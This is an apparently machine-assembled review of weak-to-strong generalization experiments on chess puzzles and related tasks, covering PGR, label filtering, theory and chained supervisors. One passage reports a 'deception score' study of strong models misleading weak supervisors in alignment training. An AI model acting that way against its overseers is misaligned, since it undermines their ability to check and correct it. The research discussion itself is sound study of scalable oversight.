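The number of labels may matter as well as the number of passes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student had far more capacity. The 50,000 weakly labelled puzzles may have been too many for GPT-4. Testing copies of each student saved at regular intervals during training would show whether accuracy peaked early and whether larger students then lost more.

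### Which mistakes can a student learn?

In the SciQ experiments with linear classifiers, students learned the mistakes they could predict and averaged out the random ones. Burns and colleagues also combined the two kinds by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used only 300 of the student's features. The student reached roughly the accuracy this supervisor had before the random errors were added, because it filtered out those errors but still learned the supervisor's own mistakes.

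In another experiment, the researchers started with correct classification labels and changed enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate. They changed labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. PGR varied widely depending on which labels they changed. When the errors were on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn, students overfitted much faster than they did to a real weak model's labels. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

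In the most extreme test, the researchers stated the weak label in every classification prompt, using text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its training target by repeating that label. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

The researchers didn't run any of these tests on chess. A chess supervisor probably makes both predictable mistakes and one-off errors. If small supervisors make more predictable mistakes than large ones, that would help explain why their students gained so little.

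The effect of student size is harder to explain this way, because every student learns from labels with the same errors. Larger students would have to be better at learning those errors, and the agreement results suggest they are worse.

### One supervisor instead of many players

A chess model can outplay everyone it learned from if those players make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games by players below a maximum rating. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 at a temperature close to 0.

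An invented example with three players and three positions shows how this works:

| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

Each player solves two of the three positions. A model trained on all their moves gives the right move a probability of two-thirds in each position. At temperature 1, the model samples moves with these probabilities, so it also solves two out of three on average. At a temperature near 0, it always plays the most common move, as if the players had taken a majority vote, and solves all three.

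Zhang and colleagues prove that if a model exactly reproduces its players' average move probabilities, it can't beat the best of them without lowering the temperature. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. In practice, most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so the model has to combine moves from similar positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

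There is no such vote with a single supervisor. If Player A labels all the puzzles, every label for position 3 is wrong, and there are no other players' moves to correct them. Taking the most common of many answers from Player A would only give Player A's favourite move again. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can outperform a single teacher whose errors are uniformly random, but a small chess model's errors are unlikely to be that random.

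The same mechanism might explain why weak labels made some large students worse. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 had learned from the games of many players, so at temperature 0 it may have played something close to their majority choice. Fine-tuning then trained it to follow one weak model instead. A larger model might lose more accuracy this way if it had learned the players' choices better.

But this benefit may have been small for OpenAI's models. In the 2024 experiments, a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that level, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less varied play in its training data. OpenAI's pretraining games came from players rated at least 1800, whose choices may vary even less. Relying on one supervisor also can't fully explain the fall in recovery, because the classification students had only one each and their PGR rose with size.

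### Too few correct labels

Very weak supervisors may get too few moves right for their students to learn from them. If a supervisor solves 20% of 50,000 puzzles, 10,000 of the student's labels are right and 40,000 are wrong. If the supervisor's most confident tenth of answers were 60% correct, keeping only those would leave 3,000 right labels and 2,000 wrong ones. The student would see fewer correct moves, but most of its labels would be right.

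Burns and colleagues found that the supervisors' confidence was usually a good guide to their accuracy. But filtering by confidence helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. This suggests that incorrect labels hold students back when they are common enough. Confidence is only one way to choose labels, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues have since trained a separate filter to choose them.

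An accuracy of 60% is only 10 points above guessing on a balanced yes/no task, but a chess model that finds the best move 60% of the time has considerable skill. The researchers don't give separate thresholds for the two settings.

A shortage of correct labels explains why PGR is low with small supervisors better than it explains why PGR falls as students get larger, because every student of the same supervisor gets the same number of correct labels. To explain the fall, the shortage would have to hurt larger students more, perhaps because they start out playing better and so have more to lose from training on wrong moves. Training students of several sizes on the same supervisor's filtered labels would test this directly.

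### Skill that is hard to bring out

Larger chess models may have had skills that weak labels couldn't elicit. The knowledge needed for language classification seems easier to elicit. When Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks as they did with fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on 50,000 correct puzzle solutions may have taught larger models some new chess as well as eliciting what they already knew. If larger models learned more from those solutions than smaller ones did, part of the rise in the ceiling would come from this teaching, which a weak supervisor probably could not match.

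More recent models show how uneven chess skill can be. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) compared play in three sets of 500 positions. The first contained positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers made the second by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position, and the third by placing pieces on random squares.

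All the language models did worse as positions became less familiar. Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, suggested illegal moves in 0.2% of the well-known positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves and 51.6% of those with randomly placed pieces. With randomly placed pieces, the GPT models without extended reasoning did no better than choosing legal moves at random, even when Pleiss and colleagues left out their illegal answers. More reasoning improved GPT-5's play in all three sets but didn't remove the difference between the sets.

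Lichess puzzles come from real games, so their positions look fairly normal, but the exact positions will rarely have appeared in a model's earlier training data. If a large model's skill depends on familiar patterns, a few thousand correct moves mixed with many wrong ones might not be enough to make it apply that skill reliably.

The evidence for this is indirect because Pleiss and colleagues tested chat models without fine-tuning them and described each board in a text code instead of listing the game's moves. They also caution that the unfamiliar positions may have been harder in other ways. Poor elicitation also can't explain why some students fell below their zero-shot baseline, because those models had already shown the skill without fine-tuning.

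A language experiment suggests how to test whether such skill remains after weak training. On a subset of the classification datasets, simple classifiers trained with correct labels on a large model's internal representations reached 72% accuracy. When Burns and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier with correct labels after fine-tuning the model on weak labels, accuracy rose to 78%. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Weak training had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model, even though the model's own answers were less accurate.

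A similar chess test would take a student trained on weak labels and briefly fine-tune it on a few hundred correct solutions. If its accuracy quickly rose well above that of an untrained model given the same solutions, the weak labels probably left its skill intact and perhaps made it easier to bring out.

### What the theory predicts

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect a student's improvement to its disagreement with its supervisor. They study regression, where a model predicts a number, and measure error as the average squared difference. If $E_w$ is the supervisor's error, $E_s$ the student's error and $M$ the average squared difference between their predictions, which the paper calls the misfit, then

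$$E_s \leq E_w - M$$

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which measures how much their predictions differ. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error can be at most 0.20.

The proof is geometric and makes two assumptions. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set, and the true function is in the set. The supervisor's function may lie outside the set, and training finds the function inside that is closest to it. The squared distance to the true function is smaller from this closest function than from the supervisor's, by at least the squared distance between the two. A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the true function, but it adds error terms.

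Larger chess students disagreed more with their supervisors, so they should have gained more if this result applied to chess, but their accuracy levelled off. Charikar and colleagues say the theorem does not cover classification, so this levelling off doesn't contradict it. They point out that any disagreement moves the student in the right direction in their setting, but that the kind of disagreement may matter in others. In chess, a student can disagree with its supervisor's wrong move by playing a different wrong move.

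Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to a measure of the difference between probability distributions, but compares student and supervisor in the reverse of the order used in ordinary training. It also doesn't guarantee that a lower loss means higher accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the convexity assumption. For cross-entropy, its analysis suggests that more confident student predictions can help, which is consistent with the success of OpenAI's confidence loss.

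According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes when it can't fit them without making additional errors elsewhere. This works well if each wrongly labeled example has similar, correctly labeled examples around it. Chess may often fail this condition because moving one pawn can change the best move. A student could then learn a wrong move in one position without getting a similar position wrong.

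*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) works out when a student beats its teacher in simplified models. In one, both use ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, the student can't beat the teacher. If the penalty is too small, the teacher fits noise in its data, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct for this. A student with too few examples for its number of parameters can do so only under further conditions.

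Their third model resembles the chess experiment more closely. Its task combines an easy, task-specific skill with a hard skill that is useful for many tasks. The teacher learns only the easy skill, while the student already knows the hard one from pretraining. After one training step on the teacher's labels, the student has learned the easy skill and kept the hard one, but Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on those labels can make it forget the hard skill. In chess, the easy skill might be answering with the best move instead of a typical human one, and the hard skill would be tactics. OpenAI's students made about 7,800 updates, so forgetting is a plausible risk, but the theorem covers only one step in a small network and doesn't predict when forgetting would begin.

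None of these results covers a task like OpenAI's chess test, which has hard labels and a different set of possible answers for each example. Wu and Sahai (2024) come closer in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, which studies classification in a simplified linear setting. They find that students either succeed or guess at random, depending on the conditions. Their proofs cover one or more yes/no labels per example, but not yet the choice of one correct class from many. Even a proof for that case would normally assume the same classes for every input, whereas the legal moves change with each chess position.

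Wu and Sahai's results also support training students on a supervisor's numerical scores, when available, instead of its final answers. This is a reason to try soft labels in chess.

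## Have later experiments found the same?

Later experiments support parts of the 2023 chess findings. With newer models, students again beat their weak supervisors on chess puzzles, and chains of models helped slightly. But PGR did not fall steadily as the student models got larger. In mathematics, chains did slightly worse than direct training.

### Chess puzzles with newer models

Uzunoğlu and colleagues published a close follow-up on chess at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They used two families of openly available models, Qwen3 from Alibaba and OLMo2 from the Allen Institute for AI. The supervisor was the smallest model in each family, with 0.6 billion parameters in Qwen3 and 1 billion in OLMo2. The students ranged from a copy of the supervisor to models with 14 billion parameters in Qwen3 and 13 billion in OLMo2.

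The puzzles again came from Lichess, but each prompt described the position instead of giving the game record. It listed whose turn it was, whether castling and en passant were possible, and which square each piece was on. For the puzzle rated 695, the prompt would put Black's queen on c6 and White's rook on c1. The model didn't have to work out the position from 43 moves, but its pretraining text probably contained far fewer positions in this form than ordinary game records.

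Before fine-tuning, every model scored 0%, and many of the answers weren't valid moves. So the researchers fine-tuned each supervisor on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers, after which the OLMo2 supervisor solved 28.5% of the test puzzles and the Qwen3 supervisor 6.9%. The students weren't first fine-tuned on correct answers, so they also had to learn from the weak labels how to write a move.

Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles, as in 2023, but made one pass through the data instead of five. The batches were also larger, so each student received about 390 updates instead of 7,800. The researchers also used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

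### Recomputing PGR

The recovery figures that Uzunoğlu and colleagues publish start from the untrained models' score of zero, so a comparison with the 2023 results requires PGR instead. For the 7B OLMo2 student trained on unfiltered weak labels, it is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{37.0 - 28.5}{52.9 - 28.5} = \frac{8.5}{24.4} \approx 0.35$$

The published recovery for this student is twice as high, at 69.9%. The same calculation for the other students gives:

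| Student | Score with weak labels | Score with correct labels | Published recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B (same size as supervisor) | 34.7% | 37.7% | 92.0% | 0.67 |
| OLMo2 7B | 37.0% | 52.9% | 69.9% | 0.35 |
| OLMo2 13B | 38.3% | 54.5% | 70.3% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (same size as supervisor) | 10.6% | 14.9% | 71.1% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 96.1% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 36.3% | 74.4% | 0.68 |
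| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 37.0% | 91.1% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95.5% | 0.95 |

Among students larger than their supervisors, PGR doesn't fall steadily with size in either family. In Qwen3, the largest student has the highest PGR.

The same-size students' supervisors trained on 10,000 correct answers, but the ceiling models trained on 50,000. A student can therefore close part of the gap just by training on more puzzles. This probably also explains some of the larger students' recovery.

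The OLMo2 results are also closer to OpenAI's than the PGRs of the two largest students suggest. From 1B to 13B, the students' accuracy rose by only 3.6 percentage points, while their ceiling rose by 16.8. The 7B student did slightly worse than the 1B model trained on correct answers. In Qwen3, by contrast, the students' scores rose along with their ceilings.

If only 6.9% of the supervisor's labels were correct, the 14B Qwen3 student trained on about 46,500 wrong moves and 3,500 right ones, yet it scored within two points of the same model trained on correct moves. The labels may have been more accurate than the supervisor's test score implies.

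Some evidence for this comes from tests of a filter that the researchers trained to predict which labels were right. They report its Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If 6.9% of the moves were right, predicting 6.9% every time would give a Brier score of 0.064. The filter scored worse, at 0.113, even though its probabilities were accurate on average. The moves in that test were therefore probably right more than 6.9% of the time.

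If the training labels were also more accurate, the Qwen3 PGRs in the table are too high. Assuming a supervisor score of 20%, they would be 0.70, 0.43, 0.81 and 0.91 for the students from 1.7B to 14B, so PGR would still not fall steadily as the students get larger.

### Why the pattern might have changed

Low ceilings probably explain part of the difference. Qwen3's ceiling rose by only 3.6 points from 4B to 14B. When larger models gain so little even from correct answers, a student can keep a high PGR without improving much. OLMo2's ceiling rose by 15 points from 1B to 7B, and its PGR fell from 0.67 to 0.35.

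These ceilings also depend on the amount of training. With correct answers, the 4B Qwen3 model solved 4.0% of the test puzzles after training on 5,000 puzzles, 28.4% after 10,000, 38.7% after 25,000 and 36.3% after 50,000. The final drop suggests that the additional puzzles didn't help or that scores vary by a few points between training runs. Even a small change in the ceiling can noticeably change the PGR. If the 1.7B model's ceiling were 25% instead of 23%, its PGR would be 0.84 instead of 0.94.

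The prompts may also have affected the results. OpenAI's larger models could already solve some puzzles before fine-tuning, so copying a weak supervisor could make them worse. A model that starts at 0% has no measured skill to lose, and it can learn how to write a legal move even from a wrong label. The lighter training also gave students less opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes.

The range of sizes was much narrower as well. The largest Qwen3 student has about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor. If compute grows with the square of model size, as EleutherAI assumed in its comparison, the student had about 540 times as much compute, while OpenAI's widest compute gap was around ten million times. The high PGRs in Qwen3 might therefore be comparable to those at small gaps in the 2023 study, which could also exceed 40%.

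All these conditions changed together, so the follow-up cannot isolate which of them mattered, but it shows that PGR does not always fall when a language model writes chess moves.

### Keeping only the labels that are probably right

Uzunoğlu and colleagues mainly wanted to test their filter, a small neural network that estimates the chance that a weak label is correct. They call it a neural trust function. Its input is the supervisor's internal state at the end of the supervisor's answer, which is a list of numbers from the last layer.

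The researchers train the filter using the supervisor's moves on puzzles with known answers, with each move marked right or wrong. They then use the filter to score the supervisor's moves on new puzzles, and train the student on the 50,000 highest-scoring moves.

About 95% of the labels that the filter kept from the Qwen3 supervisor were right, as were about 93% of those from the OLMo2 supervisor. At its test accuracy of 28.5%, the OLMo2 supervisor would need to label at least 163,000 puzzles to produce as many right moves as the filter kept. Students trained on filtered labels get the same number of puzzles as those trained on unfiltered labels, but they benefit from having theirs selected from a much larger pool.

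The filter raised the 14B Qwen3 student's score from 38.1% to 44.1%, higher than the 39.9% that the same model reached with correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles. It helped the 13B OLMo2 student much less, raising its score from 38.3% to 41.5%, still far below that model's ceiling of 54.5%.

A simpler filter, which keeps the moves the supervisor was most confident about, also helped most students. The 4B Qwen3 student scored higher with it than with the trained filter (36.9% versus 35.4%), but the 14B student did slightly worse with it than with no filter. Burns and colleagues had also found that filtering by confidence could help when the labels were very poor.

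The trained filter requires correct answers, so it is not purely weak supervision. In a separate test with the Qwen3 supervisor, the filter's ROC AUC was 0.76 after training on 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 50,000, where 0.5 is chance. A developer with 50,000 correct answers could also use them to train the student directly.

A filter trained on chess did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions (AUC 0.56), so each type of task would need its own labelled examples. The filter also uses the supervisor's internal state, which is available for a small language model but not for a human, so a filter for human labels would have to use other evidence.

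### How could filtered labels beat correct ones?

The filter changes both how many labels are right and which puzzles the student sees. It tends to keep puzzles with lower ratings, which the supervisor is more likely to solve. To test whether easier puzzles explained the gains, the researchers built a control set of puzzles drawn at random, but with the same mix of ratings as the filtered set. They kept the supervisor's moves for these puzzles without checking them.

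They also kept the filtered puzzles and replaced the supervisor's moves with the listed solutions. The scores for the Qwen3 students were:

| Training set | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random puzzles matched for difficulty, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
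| Filtered puzzles, correct labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

Easier puzzles accounted for most of the filter's benefit at 1.7B and about a third at 4B. At 8B and 14B, the easier mix lowered the score, so larger students seem to benefit from the cleaner labels or some other property of the filtered puzzles.

The comparison between filtered and random puzzles with correct labels is less clear. The filtered puzzles were better at 1.7B and 14B but slightly worse at 4B and 8B. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute most of the filter's advantage over correct labels to its choice of puzzles. This explanation fits the 14B result well but is weak in general, because the results at other sizes are mixed. Their significance tests account for the choice of test puzzles but not for differences between training runs.

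They also used Stockfish to examine the roughly 5% of kept moves that didn't match the listed solution. For each one, they compared the player's advantage after the listed move with that player's advantage after the supervisor's move. In many cases, the supervisor's move scored at least as well, and 66.1% of the moves led to a forced checkmate.

Some of these moves are probably alternative checkmates that the Lichess database doesn't list. More surprisingly, some moves scored higher than a solution Stockfish had originally selected, but two runs of the engine can disagree, especially if one searches less deeply.

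Replacing the supervisor's moves with the listed ones lowered the students' scores in all four cases, by 0.1 to 1.8 points, which suggests that some of the "wrong" labels were useful. But the filter had rated these moves as probably right, so the result doesn't show that a small model's wrong answers are usually good moves.

### Chains on the new puzzles

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained chains of Qwen3 models, starting with the 0.6B supervisor and using each student as the supervisor for the next larger one. They tried this with and without the filter:

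| Method | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, unfiltered | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| One step, filtered | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

The unfiltered chain is the closest match to OpenAI's bootstrapping. It improved accuracy by 3.1, 0.5 and 1.0 points. OpenAI also found gains in 2023, but in a different pattern, with the largest students gaining most.

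The larger Qwen3 students had less room to improve. At 14B, the directly trained student was within 1.9 points of the model trained on correct labels, and the chain closed about half of that gap. In OpenAI's experiments, direct training left much more for a chain to recover when the supervisor was far weaker than the student. The gains of 0.5 and 1.0 points could also come from variation between training runs.

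With the filter, the chain's advantage grew from 1.5 points at 4B to 4.1 at 14B. The final student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, about 8 points more than when it learned from correct labels on the same number of randomly chosen puzzles. A 14B student that learned from an 8B supervisor in one filtered step solved 46.1%.

That last comparison is relevant to whether chained models make good supervisors. The 8B model in the chain had learned only from filtered weak labels, but it produced a better student than an 8B supervisor outside the chain. The chained model may just have been more accurate, though, because supervisors outside the chain had only brief training on puzzles.

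The filtered chain also used correct answers repeatedly, unlike OpenAI's chains. Each new supervisor needs a new filter, because the filter reads that model's internal state, and each filter needs puzzles with known answers. In the 2023 chains, only the first model trained on correct answers. The 48.2% therefore doesn't measure what weak supervision can do alone.

### Chains in mathematics

In September 2026, Bao and colleagues tested whether the benefit of OpenAI's chess chains would carry over to a different training method in mathematics, and they found no benefit.

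Their method is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions instead of copying the teacher's. For each token in a solution, the teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write that token at that point. If $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $p_S$ is the student's, the reward is

$$r = \log p_T - \log p_S$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is about 0.47, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.1, the reward is about −1.61, and training makes the token less likely. The teacher therefore scores the student's own steps, and the student never has to imitate a weaker model's whole solution.

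The researchers used five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 14B. They first trained the 0.5B model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding solutions that reached the right answer. In the chains, this model taught a larger one, the best version of that model taught the next, and so on. The comparison students learned directly from the 0.5B model.

They also tested a variant that compares the teacher's probability after reinforcement learning with its probability before. This rewards the student for following what the teacher learned from that training, rather than everything the teacher does. The best scores were:

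| Student | Direct | Chain | Direct, variant | Chain, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Every chain did worse than direct training, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones, but most of the differences are small. With about 6,300 test problems, a difference between two scores near 77% has a standard error of about 0.75 points, and the researchers ran each combination only once. The results are good evidence that chains didn't help, but weaker evidence that they lowered scores.

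A larger teacher helped when it was itself trained by reinforcement learning. Bao and colleagues trained a 1.5B model this way. It scored 63.6% and raised a 7B student to 77.5%, above the 72.7% it reached with the 0.5B teacher. The intermediate models in the chains had no reinforcement learning of their own. The researchers suggest that each step may pass on only some of what the first teacher learned.

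They also fitted a formula to the results. With $N_S$ and $N_T$ for the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters, $G_T$ for the teacher's score and $G$ for the student's best score, it is

$$1 - G \approx 0.97\, N_S^{-0.30}\, N_T^{0.27}\, (1 - G_T)^{0.95}$$

This version applies to teachers no larger than their students. The student's error rate falls almost in proportion to the teacher's, but it rises with the teacher's size, so the smaller of two equally accurate teachers should produce the better student.

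For a 3B student, the formula gives about 64% with the original 0.5B teacher and about 62% with the 1.5B model from the chain. The larger teacher is more accurate (53.0% compared with 39.8%), but not by enough to offset the effect of its size. The formula was fitted to data that included the chains, so this is a description of the result rather than an independent prediction.

A separate test supports the formula. The researchers stopped training a 3B teacher early, when it scored 66.0%. This teacher raised a 7B student to only 73.8%, whereas the slightly less accurate 1.5B teacher raised it to 77.5%. If chess supervisors behaved the same way, an intermediate model would have to be much more accurate than the model before it to be worth using.

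### When students copied the solutions instead

Another experiment by Bao and colleagues is closer to OpenAI's training method. They first fine-tuned students on solutions written by the 0.5B teacher, then switched to on-policy distillation. The fine-tuning stage lowered the 14B student's accuracy by 32 percentage points, to near its teacher's level.

Even after on-policy distillation, students that had gone through the copying stage still scored lower than students that had skipped it, by 6.6 points at 3B, 15.7 at 7B and 19.4 at 14B. This resembles the chess students that fell below their zero-shot baseline, and here the loss clearly grew with the size of the student.

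It also suggests why the chains might have given different results. OpenAI's chess students copied their supervisors' answers, and direct training worked badly across wide gaps between supervisor and student, so there was room for intermediate models to help. With on-policy distillation, a 0.5B teacher that scored 39.8% could train a 14B student that scored 77.7%, which left much less room for intermediate models to improve the result.

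Bao and colleagues used on-policy distillation in all their chains. Chains of students that copied written solutions would be a better comparison with chess, and intermediate models could help a lot there because copying causes large losses.

### Two experiments with one intermediate model

Two papers from 2024 found some benefit from adding a single intermediate model, in tasks far from chess.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, trained models to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones. Small GPT-2 and OPT models chose between pairs of replies, and the larger Mistral-7B trained on their choices. The researchers also tried adding an intermediate model, testing every available model between each weak supervisor and Mistral-7B. They report higher accuracy with an intermediate model than with direct training.

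Their main concern was what happens when a student also trains on a conflicting goal, in this case being helpful. They took the examples that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it, and counted those where the strong model was at least 75% confident in the right answer and the weak supervisor wasn't. They used this confidence gap to identify knowledge that the strong model had and the supervisor lacked.

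Yang and colleagues call this share a deception score. It was consistently lower with an intermediate model, but still substantial. The score measures where the errors occur, not whether the model intends to deceive. A strong model will tend to have more of its errors in this category simply because it knows more.

The accuracy result differs from OpenAI's preliminary finding that bootstrapping didn't help in reward modelling, which also involves choosing between replies. Yang and colleagues used much smaller models and a training method that adjusts the student's own replies. They ran each experiment once, and the chained and directly trained students learned from different sets of 4,000 examples.

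In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024), Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o-mini to answer like a pirate without making its answers less accurate. Weak models such as Llama 2 7B wrote pirate-style answers, some with factual errors. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these answers, then trained GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers.

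GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the final models scored between 2.9 and 5.3 for content, depending on which weak model had written the first answers. Somerstep and colleagues found that the intermediate step somewhat reduced the loss of accuracy compared with direct training, but not enough.

Another method worked much better, raising content scores to between 7.1 and 7.6. The researchers put several weak answers in the strong model's prompt as examples of the style, had it write new answers, and fine-tuned it on those. The strong model could then learn the style from the weak answers without training on their factual errors.

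This task has a different aim from chess. GPT-4o-mini already knew the facts, so the best it could do was keep its accuracy while changing its style. Somerstep and colleagues therefore argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same model without weak supervision. By that standard, a chess student that beats its supervisor but falls below its own zero-shot baseline does not show weak-to-strong generalization.

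The chain experiments differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| Experiment | What students learn from | Rounds of student training | Use of correct answers after the first supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chess | Supervisor's moves | 3 | None |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, unfiltered | Supervisor's moves | Up to 4 | None |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, filtered | Moves the filter rates highly | Up to 4 | Training each filter |
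| Bao and colleagues | Teacher's probabilities for the student's own solutions | 2 to 4 | Choosing the best version of each model |
| Yang and colleagues | Supervisor's choices between replies | 2 | Separate examples of helpful replies |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Supervisor's written answers | 2 | None |

Intermediate models helped at least a little in all four experiments where students learned from a supervisor's unfiltered moves, answers or choices, but not in the one that used on-policy distillation. This fits the idea that chains of intermediate models help by limiting the damage from imitation, but that remains a hypothesis because the experiments also differed in their tasks and models.

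### A paper that repeats the 2023 design

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) also describes weak-to-strong training on Lichess chess puzzles. It resembles a replication because its methods match OpenAI's in unusual detail, including 22 language tasks, three rounds of bootstrapping, and the same weights and warm-up period for the auxiliary confidence loss.

The models also match. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that span seven orders of magnitude in compute, a series OpenAI has not made public. They write that they used the models through OpenAI's programming interface and replaced each one's final layer, which would require access to the model's internals.

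Somerstep and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models in the same year, but couldn't use OpenAI's confidence loss because they had no access to the models' weights. They approximated it by adding the strong model's own answers to the training data. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe using the loss itself.

Their chess figures should therefore not count as independent evidence. A replication would need new training runs on models that the researchers could modify. Given the overlap with the 2023 design, it is at least as plausible that the figures restate OpenAI's results as that they come from new runs.
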